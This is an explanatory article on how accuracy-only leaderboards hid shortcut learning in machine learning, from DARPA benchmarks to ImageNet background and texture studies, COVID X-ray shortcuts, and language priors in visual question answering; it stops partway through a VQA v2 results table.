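# How accuracy-only leaderboards shaped the neglect of reasoning validity in machine learning research

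## What does a leaderboard measure, and what does it leave out?

In machine learning, programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers judge most new methods by accuracy, the share of questions on a shared test that a system answers correctly, and publish leaderboards that rank systems by this score. Accuracy measures only whether answers are right, and a system can reach right answers in ways that have little to do with the task. For example, a program built to answer questions about photographs may do well using only the wording of the questions. Researchers have found this problem in image recognition, question answering about pictures, tests of language understanding, and the tuning of models that take both images and text. They have also devised tests that expose it, but researchers who propose new methods don't have to include them.

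### Test sets, benchmarks and the state of the art

A typical learning problem starts with a collection of examples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer that counts as correct. In a collection of handwritten digits, the input is a small image and the label is the digit. Researchers split the collection into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they keep out of training. Statisticians call this the holdout method. A model that only memorised its training examples would do badly on the test set.

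Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical account of the practice, write the measured quantity as an average. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the scoring rule. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is $1 - \hat{R}(f)$. The number estimates how the model would do, on average, on endless fresh examples of the same kind. Three conditions together make that estimate trustworthy: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them. The last condition bites more often than rankings suggest. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a two-point lead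 on a test that small means very little. Leaderboards rarely report error bars, as Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, point out.

A benchmark is a fixed dataset, task and scoring rule on which researchers compare different systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a research community must also adopt it as a shared framework for comparison. The best score published so far is the "state of the art". MNIST, an early benchmark, consists of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. One of its creators, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces the list as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%, and the best entry, a combination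 of neural networks, had 0.7%. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers treat MNIST as solved.

Beating the state of the art has since become the usual way to justify a new method. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for this norm.

### Why a funder wanted a number

The practice grew out of a dispute over research funding. In the 1960s John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, set out to stop what he saw as waste in language technology. A committee he chaired persuaded the US government in 1966 to end its funding of machine translation, and a letter he published in 1969 did even more damage to speech recognition. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the IBM speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce accused the field of living on "glamour" and "deceit", but he also objected to its methods.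 "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote, because a researcher would build an elaborate system, it would do little or fail for obscure reasons, and nobody would learn anything definite from it.

Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group there compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a metric that a computer could calculate. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had paid for promises about machine intelligence but had no good way of telling whether anyone had kept them. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA that used the same approach as Jelinek's group, but to compare whole research groups. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out the rules for an early round, which used selected recordings as well as "live talkers".

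According to Liberman, DARPA's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that this programme would be different, and many researchers complained that the constant testing was like being back in kindergarten. But the programme also gave newcomers a well-defined task and the data to attempt it, and it gave researchers common goals. Perhaps most important, it produced evidence of gradual progress, which could justify decades of steady funding without a breakthrough product. Church and Hestness report that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

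The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes its three parts as a public training dataset, competitors who try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who automatically reports each rule's score on test data that the competitors cannot see. Donoho calls the combination of this framework with a culture of prediction the "secret sauce" of machine learning, and observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied it systematically. This is a correlation, and good data and measurable goals may have made both success and benchmarks easier to achieve in those fields. Still, the framework seems to deserve a good deal of credit.

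The method spread from speech to machine translation, text retrieval and summarisation. Machine learning researchers outside the DARPA programmes took a similar turn at about the same time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces this turn to a need for more rigorous evaluation on concrete tasks. A repository of datasets that David Aha started as a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, helped to meet that need. In computer vision, Raji and colleagues identify FERET, a US face recognition programme that began in 1993, as one of the first such efforts. Before FERET, researchers had reported results on a common database for few face recognition algorithms. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in classifying photographs that ran from 2010 to 2017, then made the leaderboard central to vision research. In 2012 a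 neural network called AlexNet won the contest by about 11 percentage points and set off the boom in deep learning.

Raji and colleagues centre their criticism on a shift in the claims made for benchmarks. DARPA's tasks were narrow and practical. Someone who buys a dictation system wants correct transcripts, so a test that resembles the buyer's recordings measures roughly what the buyer is paying for. Later benchmarks came with broader claims about "visual understanding" or "language understanding". How a system gets its answers matters much more to such claims, but the scoring rule stayed the same.

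### What a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, which they write as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Bolder inferences need more assumptions. On this view, a leaderboard is well suited to the modest purpose of ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings, rather than the scores behind them, are the main thing benchmarks offer science. He finds this surprising because researchers put test sets on the internet, against the textbook advice to lock them away.

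A reliable ranking doesn't necessarily show how capable the systems are. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the underlying property that explains the result. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but if the questions were trivially easy, neither may be any good.

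Easy questions can make a score misleading, but the most important cause here is the shortcut, a pattern in a dataset that yields correct answers without the intended ability. Suppose that in a set of questions about photographs, most questions about the colour of a bus have the answer "red". A model can learn this from the training set without learning anything about buses. The holdout method doesn't detect the problem, because the test set comes from the same source and has the same surplus of red buses. Drawing all examples from one fixed source makes accuracy a good estimate, but it also lets the shortcut keep working. The scoring rule $\ell$ doesn't detect the shortcut either, because it only compares the model's answer with the label, regardless of how the model reached that answer.

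### Grounding and soundness

Accuracy does not measure reasoning validity, which is whether a model reached a correct answer from the relevant evidence by steps that support it. Reasoning validity has two parts, grounding and soundness. Grounding means that the answer depends on the evidence it should rest on, such as the image in a question about an image. Soundness means that the stated reasoning supports the answer.

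Accuracy can give the same score to sound and faulty reasoning, as an invented example shows. A picture shows five people at a table, two of them in hats, and the question is how many people are wearing hats. One model writes that there are five people and three are bareheaded, so two are wearing hats. Another writes that there are four people and two are bareheaded, so two are wearing hats. Its subtraction is correct, but it has miscounted both the people and the bare heads. A third model correctly reports five people and three bare heads, but doesn't use those facts to reach its answer. It concludes that the answer is two because groups at a table usually include two hats. All three models answer "two", so all three are scored as correct.

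*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for grading written reasoning, makes much the same distinction between "groundedness" and "validity", using "validity" only for the inference. Usage varies, so it helps to check which sense an author intends. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses "validity" to mean that the written steps form a sound line of reasoning. It says validity matters in practice even when the answer is right, because one wrong step can do harm later if people use the steps for teaching or debugging, or if a software agent acts on them.

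Many current models write out a reasoning trace, a text that precedes the final answer. A fluent trace does not prove either part of reasoning validity, and its steps may be wrong even when the answer is right. The survey cites a 2024 study, ProcessBench, in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models in that study are now old, so the figure should not be read as a current rate, but it shows that such traces need not be rare on hard problems. The survey also describes "shortcut reasoning", where a model guesses the answer directly from the question and produces an invalid chain of steps along with it.

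A flawless reasoning trace does not establish that an answer is grounded in the picture. A model could take "red" from the wording of the question and then write that the picture shows a red bus. If the bus is red, the trace is true even though the color came from the question. Careful grading of the text catches many faults. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, scores traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, and deducts points for invented facts. But graders cannot tell from the trace alone whether the picture affected the answer. They have to change or remove the picture and see whether the answer changes.

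### Two models that score 70 out of 100

In another invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions about pictures, and each gets 70 right. Model A gets all 70 answers from the pictures. Model B gets 50 from the wording of the questions and 20 from the pictures. The questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses add almost nothing to either score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with pictures | 70 | 70 |
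| Correct answers without pictures | 0 | 50 |
| Difference | 70 | 20 |

A leaderboard would list the two models as tied because both score 70. When the experimenter removes the pictures, Model A has no basis for its answers, while Model B still scores 50. Comparing the two runs shows how much each model relies on the pictures, which the accuracy score alone hides. This would matter to anyone who wanted to use the models, because on new photographs where the wording no longer predicts the answer, Model A should still score about 70 and Model B about 20.

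(With four answer options per question, Model A would still get about 25 right by chance when blind, so the result of such a test needs comparing with chance and not with zero.)

### Three basic validity checks

A validity check is any test of how a model reached an answer, rather than whether the answer was correct. The check in the example removes part of the input. Researchers call a model that receives only part of the input a partial-input baseline, or a "blind" model when the missing part is the image. They can train such a model without images from the start, which measures how well the rest of the input predicts the answers in the dataset. They can also blank out the images for a model that has already been trained, which is closer to a test of that model.

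Removing the pictures also has a limitation, because it doesn't establish whether a particular model ignores them when they are available. Suppose Model C takes 70 answers from the pictures when it has them and relies on the wording when it doesn't. Without pictures it scores 50, the same as Model B. A high score without pictures therefore proves only that a model can pass the test without the evidence.

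Changing one fact separates Models B and C. The experimenter keeps the question but swaps the picture for one in which the bus is blue. The two examples form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they share a question but differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. Model B still answers "red" and loses the 50 points it got from the wording, while Model C keeps its 70 if it handles the new pictures as well as the old ones. The drawback is the work of finding or making the second picture and checking that nothing else relevant has changed.

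The remaining approach is to inspect what the answer depends on. For an image, an experimenter can cover one region at a time and record how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. If covering the bus makes no difference to the answer about its colour, something is wrong, while a change shows that the model used that region somehow, though perhaps not in the right way. For written steps, *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends verifying the arithmetic, checking proofs in formal domains, or replaying an agent's calls to outside tools. These checks test soundness, while removing or altering the picture tests grounding, and a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

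### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt describes it as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement, which is what a leaderboard does.

Suppose Model B's developers produce a new version that gets 60 answers right from the wording and 15 from the pictures. It scores 75, passes Model A and becomes the state of the art, although it uses the pictures less than the previous version did. The developers have not cheated. They kept the version with the higher score and could not tell from the score where the extra points came from.

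The law describes a tendency, and some measures have held up under pressure. One is BLEU, which scores machine translations by comparing them with human ones. Church and Hestness report that automatically tuning systems for a higher BLEU score "worked remarkably well", although it might have been expected to produce bad translations that happened to score well. ImageNet also supported real improvements through nearly a decade of fierce competition. How much harm this pressure does seems to depend on the dataset. Where a shortcut is easier to learn than the skill, selecting systems by score will tend to favour the shortcut. Running a blind baseline before the competition starts gives at least a rough idea of how many points systems can gain through shortcuts.

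## What did high scores in image recognition hide?

An image classifier's only input is the picture it labels, so a blind baseline would reveal very little, and researchers have had to find other checks. Some have tested classifiers on pictures from a different dataset. Others have altered part of a picture and recorded whether the label changed.

### Datasets with a signature

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 well-known datasets a photograph came from. They trained it on 1,000 pictures from each dataset and tested it on 300 others from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The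 cars themselves differed between datasets. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

A signature like this does harm only if classifiers learn it along with the object. To find out whether they do, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own datasets and 27.5% on the others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9% on its own dataset, while the one trained on a dataset called PASCAL VOC scored only 35.2% on its own. Despite this gap, the two were about equally good at finding cars in the four datasets that were new to both, averaging about 28% and 30%.

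Only part of this fall comes from shortcuts. As Torralba and Efros concede, if a dataset contains only racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could work out that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

By 2011 it was almost impossible to publish a recognition paper at CVPR, a leading vision conference, without a quantitative evaluation, but Torralba and Efros found virtually no papers that tested across datasets. They later listed what they called "a few heroic efforts" on the project's web page. Cross-dataset testing remained an optional addition to the usual score.

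Larger datasets haven't removed the signatures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three huge collections of internet images and a modern neural network. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets at random from a single collection. The network could tell these apart only by memorising individual pictures, and the task soon became intractable. This shows that the real collections differ in ways a network can learn, but it doesn't show that networks trained to recognise objects use those differences.

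### The horse and the copyright tag

PASCAL VOC was a contest in recognising 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the contest's 2007 pictures. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that turns small patches of a picture into statistics and applies a linear rule to them. The network was clearly better over all 20 classes, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

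The researchers then traced which pixels had produced each answer. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score $f(x)$ that a model gives to a label and works backwards, dividing the score among the $d$ parts of the input so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the whole:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x)$$

A heatmap displays the shares. The network's largest shares fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

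Heatmaps can mislead, so editing the pictures gives more convincing evidence. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. The tag can't explain the whole score, since most of the horse pictures had none. Hurdles and other show-jumping scenery seem to account for a good part of the rest.

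According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for years. The training and test pictures both came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the contest's ranking by average precision could not expose the problem. Researchers now call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them.

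The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the others by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to treat as a sign of the class. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with a program that sorted the heatmaps into groups. This suggests that a quick look at a few examples is a weak check.

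### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran a test closer to a blind baseline. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made versions of the pictures with the object removed or the background replaced. In one version, they covered the object with strips copied from the background.

Models trained on ordinary pictures from the nine classes still labelled 42% to 46% of these object-free pictures correctly, compared with 11% by chance. That accuracy came partly from the scenery and partly from the size of the covered area, which was also a clue to the object. Models trained on the full ImageNet dataset labelled only 12% to 21% correctly.

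A second test showed that the full ImageNet models also relied on backgrounds. The researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions had the same cutting and pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for the ImageNet models and 13 to 22 for the nine-class models. The best nine-class model scored 97.6% on the original pictures, 91.0% with a background of the right class and 78.0% with a random one.

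More accurate models generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, so competition on accuracy seems to have reduced this weakness somewhat. But more accurate models were also better at labelling backgrounds alone. The most effective remedy, training a model on pictures with random backgrounds, raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17 points but lowered it on the original ones. The remedy would therefore make a model look worse in a ranking based on ordinary accuracy. Xiao and colleagues released their test pictures as a public challenge, separate from the standard ImageNet score.

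### Texture or shape?

Even a classifier that uses the object itself may not recognise it the way people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process a picture by combining information from small neighbouring regions. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four networks.

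Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. This network chose the shape 81% of the time and handled almost every kind of image distortion they tried better than the standard one. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then on ordinary ones alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

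Later work has challenged the texture explanation. In the mixed pictures, the texture filled the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as researchers gradually restored a whitened background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

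Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time instead of setting two kinds against each other. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes but keeps texture, it kept 28%. A network that relied mainly on texture should have lost more accuracy from the smoothing than from the shuffling.

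| | Accuracy on original pictures | Share kept after 6 × 6 shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 93.6% | 76% |

The scores in the first column are close partly because the researchers mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with confidence. Even so, the basic ResNet-50 ranks ahead of the other two models on ordinary accuracy and far behind them on the shuffling test.

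Shuffling is also flawed because it creates artificial edges between the pieces, and smoothing weakens texture without removing it. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still perform well without it. The evidence suggests that older ImageNet networks depended on small local details much more than people do, and that newer training methods reduce this dependence. The claim that CNNs inherently rely mainly on texture now looks too strong. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally showed less texture bias. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that small corruptions of the pictures can still cause sharp drops in accuracy.

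According to Burgert and colleagues, the mixed pictures became the de facto standard for studying which features a network uses. They remained a specialist test alongside ImageNet accuracy.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind with similar data. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any feature that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

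The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. To find the cause, the researchers used heatmaps, which often highlighted the markers that radiographers add to show the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources.

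Testing at a new hospital is a sensible check, but it can miss shortcuts that work there too. For example, the models used patients' positions, which also worked as a clue in the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. They want developers to examine what a model relies on before any clinic uses it. That would be a condition for deployment and wouldn't change how researchers rank models.

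Researchers can also check the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one known shortcut. In these tests, sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes may still contain shortcuts that were not tested. One of the three supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish COVID-19 cases, and models trained on these cases together with negative X-rays from a nearby hospital also did badly on outside data.

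### When is a correlated cue an error?

Backgrounds and textures are often real evidence. People use context to recognise a blurred object, and a boat is more likely than a horse to be on water. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than those trained on everyday photographs or medical images, which is reasonable for labels such as "field" or "residential area". Participants in the experiment with mixed pictures were told that there was no right or wrong answer, so a network that chooses "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin differs from people but isn't necessarily wrong.

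Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, offer a useful distinction between a learning problem, which is a particular dataset with a scoring rule, and a task, which is the ability that the dataset is supposed to represent. Within the learning problem, any cue that predicts the label is legitimate, including a copyright tag. Whether it helps with the task depends on whether the correlation holds elsewhere. In terms of odds,

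$$\frac{P(\text{horse} \mid \text{tag})}{P(\text{no horse} \mid \text{tag})} = \frac{P(\text{horse})}{P(\text{no horse})} \times \frac{P(\text{tag} \mid \text{horse})}{P(\text{tag} \mid \text{no horse})}$$

Suppose that 5% of the pictures show horses, and that the tag appears on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The last fraction, the ratio of these two rates, is then 200, and a tagged picture has about a 91% chance of showing a horse. In a collection where the tag is equally common on all pictures, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 5%. A model that learned the 91% figure would be badly wrong in the second collection, although it had drawn a correct inference from its training data.

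Water makes a boat more likely almost everywhere, so a model can reasonably use it as evidence, but the model can give it too much weight. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the Fisher vector classifier on an image of a shipwreck on land, it treated the missing water as strong evidence against a boat and labelled the image "aeroplane". The clearly visible hull should have outweighed the setting. Researchers can test this weighting directly by swapping the background behind a visible object.

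Even a correlation that holds everywhere can be the wrong evidence for a particular use. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 were more common in one sex, a model could raise its score by inferring the patient's sex from the X-ray. That inference might be valid at every hospital. But a doctor who had already considered the patient's sex would count it twice by treating the model's answer as independent evidence from the lungs.

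## How did visual question answering models score well without using the image?

Visual question answering models receive a picture and a question about it, so researchers can withhold the picture and measure how much accuracy remains. On the field's main dataset, models kept most of their accuracy without the picture, largely because of how people had written the questions. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers measured this effect, identified its cause and rebuilt the dataset to weaken it.

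### The task and the contest

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected three questions about each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the questions while looking at the photographs. The researchers asked them to imagine a smart robot that could recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and to stump it with a question that any person could easily answer from the picture. They also told the workers to write only questions that required the picture. The questions ranged from "How many bikes are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?". The researchers hoped this variety would test vision, language and common sense together, and named helping visually impaired people as one use for the technology.

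Ten other workers then answered each question, since people often disagree or choose different words. A model's answer scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official software scores an answer against every group of nine of the ten people and averages the results, which is slightly stricter than scoring it against all ten at once. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) explains that an answer earns 100% if at least four people gave it, 90% for three, 60% for two and 30% for one. If six people call a dog brown, three call it tan and one calls it beige, a model gets 100% for "brown", 90% for "tan" and 30% for "beige". People who could see the picture scored 83.30%, which is a fairer ceiling for models than 100%.

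In 2016, the dataset's creators also started a yearly contest with a public leaderboard. On their website, VQA (2016), they asked authors to report accuracy on one standard part of the test set and to compare it with the leaderboard. To stop entrants from tuning their models to the test, they kept the answers secret, allowed each entrant at most five submissions to the standard part, and held back a reserve part to catch models that did suspiciously well on the standard one. But these precautions couldn't expose a shortcut that worked on every part of the test set, and workers had written the questions for every part in the same way.

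### A warning in the first results

The founding paper already included a blind baseline, a version of its best model that received only the question. The baseline scored 50.39%, and the full model scored 57.75%. In an early version of the paper, which used simpler models and less data, adding the image raised accuracy only from 26.91% to 27.28%.

People who could not see the picture scored 40.81%, about ten points lower than the blind model. They had only common sense to rely on, while the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's questions and answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they were asked for a plausible answer rather than the most likely one. Still, the gap suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to the dataset.

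A breakdown of a simpler model's scores also shows that the picture added little on some types of question. On questions that began "Is there", the model scored 86.50% without the picture and 86.37% with it, while people without the picture scored 72.48%. On "How many" questions, adding the picture lowered the model's score from 43.78% to 40.33%. The picture helped most where a general impression of the scene was enough, and on "What sport" questions it raised accuracy from 37.96% to 81.12%. But "What sport" questions made up less than 1% of the dataset, compared with about 10% for "How many". Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, concluded that scores in the field were inflated and depended mostly on the easier questions.

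Agrawal, Lu and colleagues interpreted their own results more hopefully, taking people's low scores without the picture as evidence that visual understanding was critical to the task. It was critical for people, but the blind model had answered many of the questions correctly without it.

Other researchers soon found that very simple models could compete with elaborate ones. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, built a model that ignored the order of the words in the question. It scored 55.72%, while the more complex networks they compared it with scored between 52.62% and 57.22%. The model gave each possible answer a score $r$ by adding a contribution from the words to one from the picture:

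$$r = r_{\text{words}} + r_{\text{picture}}$$

For a photograph of a baseball game and the question "What are they doing?", the model answered "playing baseball" with a score of 10.67, of which 8.66 came from the words of the question and 2.01 from the picture. With the words alone, it would have answered "playing wii", which scored 10.62, so the picture changed the answer even though it supplied less than a fifth of the score. For a question about the colour of a sofa, the words alone were enough to produce the right answer.

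*Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) tested a model on Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset, without the picture or the question. Given only the four possible answers, the model picked the right one 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With the question, it reached 58.5%, better than an earlier system that had the picture and an attention mechanism, which gives some regions of the picture more weight than others. Adding the picture raised the model's accuracy to 67.1%, then the state of the art.

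Jabri and colleagues concluded that current systems were not significantly better than systems built to exploit dataset biases. That conclusion seems too strong for Visual7W as a whole, where including the picture raised the score by almost nine points. It fits questions about colours and shapes better, since their best model scored about 57% on those and the version without the picture scored 52%.

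### Same question, different pictures

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested how models behave when given the picture by asking the same question about different pictures. They used the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different pictures, such as "How many zebras?", and counted how often each model gave the same answer.

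They also gave the models partial questions, adding words from left to right, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. They ran both tests on three models. The founding paper's model processed the picture as a whole. The other two used attention. One was a "co-attention" model that was top of the leaderboard in early June 2016, and the other was MCB, which won that year's contest.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with the same answer on at least half the pictures | Questions with the final answer already given after half the words |
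|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper's model | 54.13% | 56% | 40% |
| Co-attention | 57.02% | 42% | 49% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 40% | 45% |

The more accurate models changed their answers more often when the picture changed. This is some evidence that competition on accuracy was pushing models to use the picture more, though three models are too few to establish a trend and the last two hardly differ. Reading of the question did not improve in the same way, since both attention models settled on an answer early in the question more often than the founding paper's model did. On yes/no questions, the co-attention model was as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question.

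Even a perfect model would repeat an answer that was correct for most of a question's pictures, so the 56% is not an error rate. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half of the pictures, the three models' accuracy averaged 56%, 60% and 73%, each higher than that model's overall accuracy. One such question was "What covers the ground?", which workers asked only when the ground was covered with snow. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh concede that the models' behaviour was "in some sense 'correct'", because training is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset.

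### Questions written by people who could see the answer

The snow question is an example of a language prior, the tendency of a question's wording to predict its answer whatever the image shows. Some priors reflect the world, since most bananas are yellow. Others reflect the choice of photographs in the dataset, where "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is".

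The most damaging priors seem to have come from the way workers wrote the questions. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) studied a companion dataset of clipart scenes and found that answering "no" to all 22 questions beginning "Are there leaves on" scored 98.18%. Many of the scenes had trees full of leaves, but workers saw the scene before they wrote the question and thought to ask about leaves only when the leaves were missing. With photographs, seeing the image first usually favoured "yes", because workers asked about things they could see, such as a clock tower. A program that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on them.

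Such priors would be useless to the visually impaired people whom the dataset's creators hoped to help. Someone who can't see the room and asks whether it has a clock gives no hint of the answer by asking.

Zhang and colleagues compared three models on yes/no questions about the clipart scenes. A blind model scored 78.90%, a model with a summary of the whole scene 78.49%, and their own model, which focused on the objects named in the question, 79.20%. Using the image therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. To create counterfactual pairs, they then asked workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud.

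The blind model could not get any of the pairs right. The whole-scene model got 3.20% of them right after training on the original data and 23.13% after training on the balanced data, while the object-based model got 9.84% and 34.73%. Even after training on the balanced data, the whole-scene model was slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each scene.

Retraining also lowered the object-based model's accuracy on the original test questions, from 79.20% to 72.80%, because the model had lost the priors that still worked there. As with the random backgrounds in image recognition, correcting the shortcut would have made a model look worse on the established test.

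### Pairing the photographs

Workers could edit clipart but not photographs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) therefore searched for a second photograph for each question. Their team included some of the original dataset's creators. They used a neural network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and a worker looked through these for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to show a woman doing something else. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

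In the original data, "yes" was the right answer to 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock", and "no" was right for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". A model could exploit both patterns even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall, so collecting equal numbers of each answer across the whole dataset would not have been enough. In the notation of Goyal and colleagues, $P(A \mid Q)$, the distribution of answers given the question, had to become less predictable, rather than $P(A)$, the distribution of answers overall.

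The result was VQA v2, with about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, almost twice as many as the original. Goyal and colleagues tested existing models on it before and after retraining them. To separate the effect of balance from that of more data, they also retrained the models on a balanced subset about the size of the original training set.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | Co-attention | MCB | MCB's lead over question only |
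|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21% | 57.09% | 60.36% | 12.15 points |
| Original | Balanced | 41.40% | 50.31% | 54.22% | 12.82 points |
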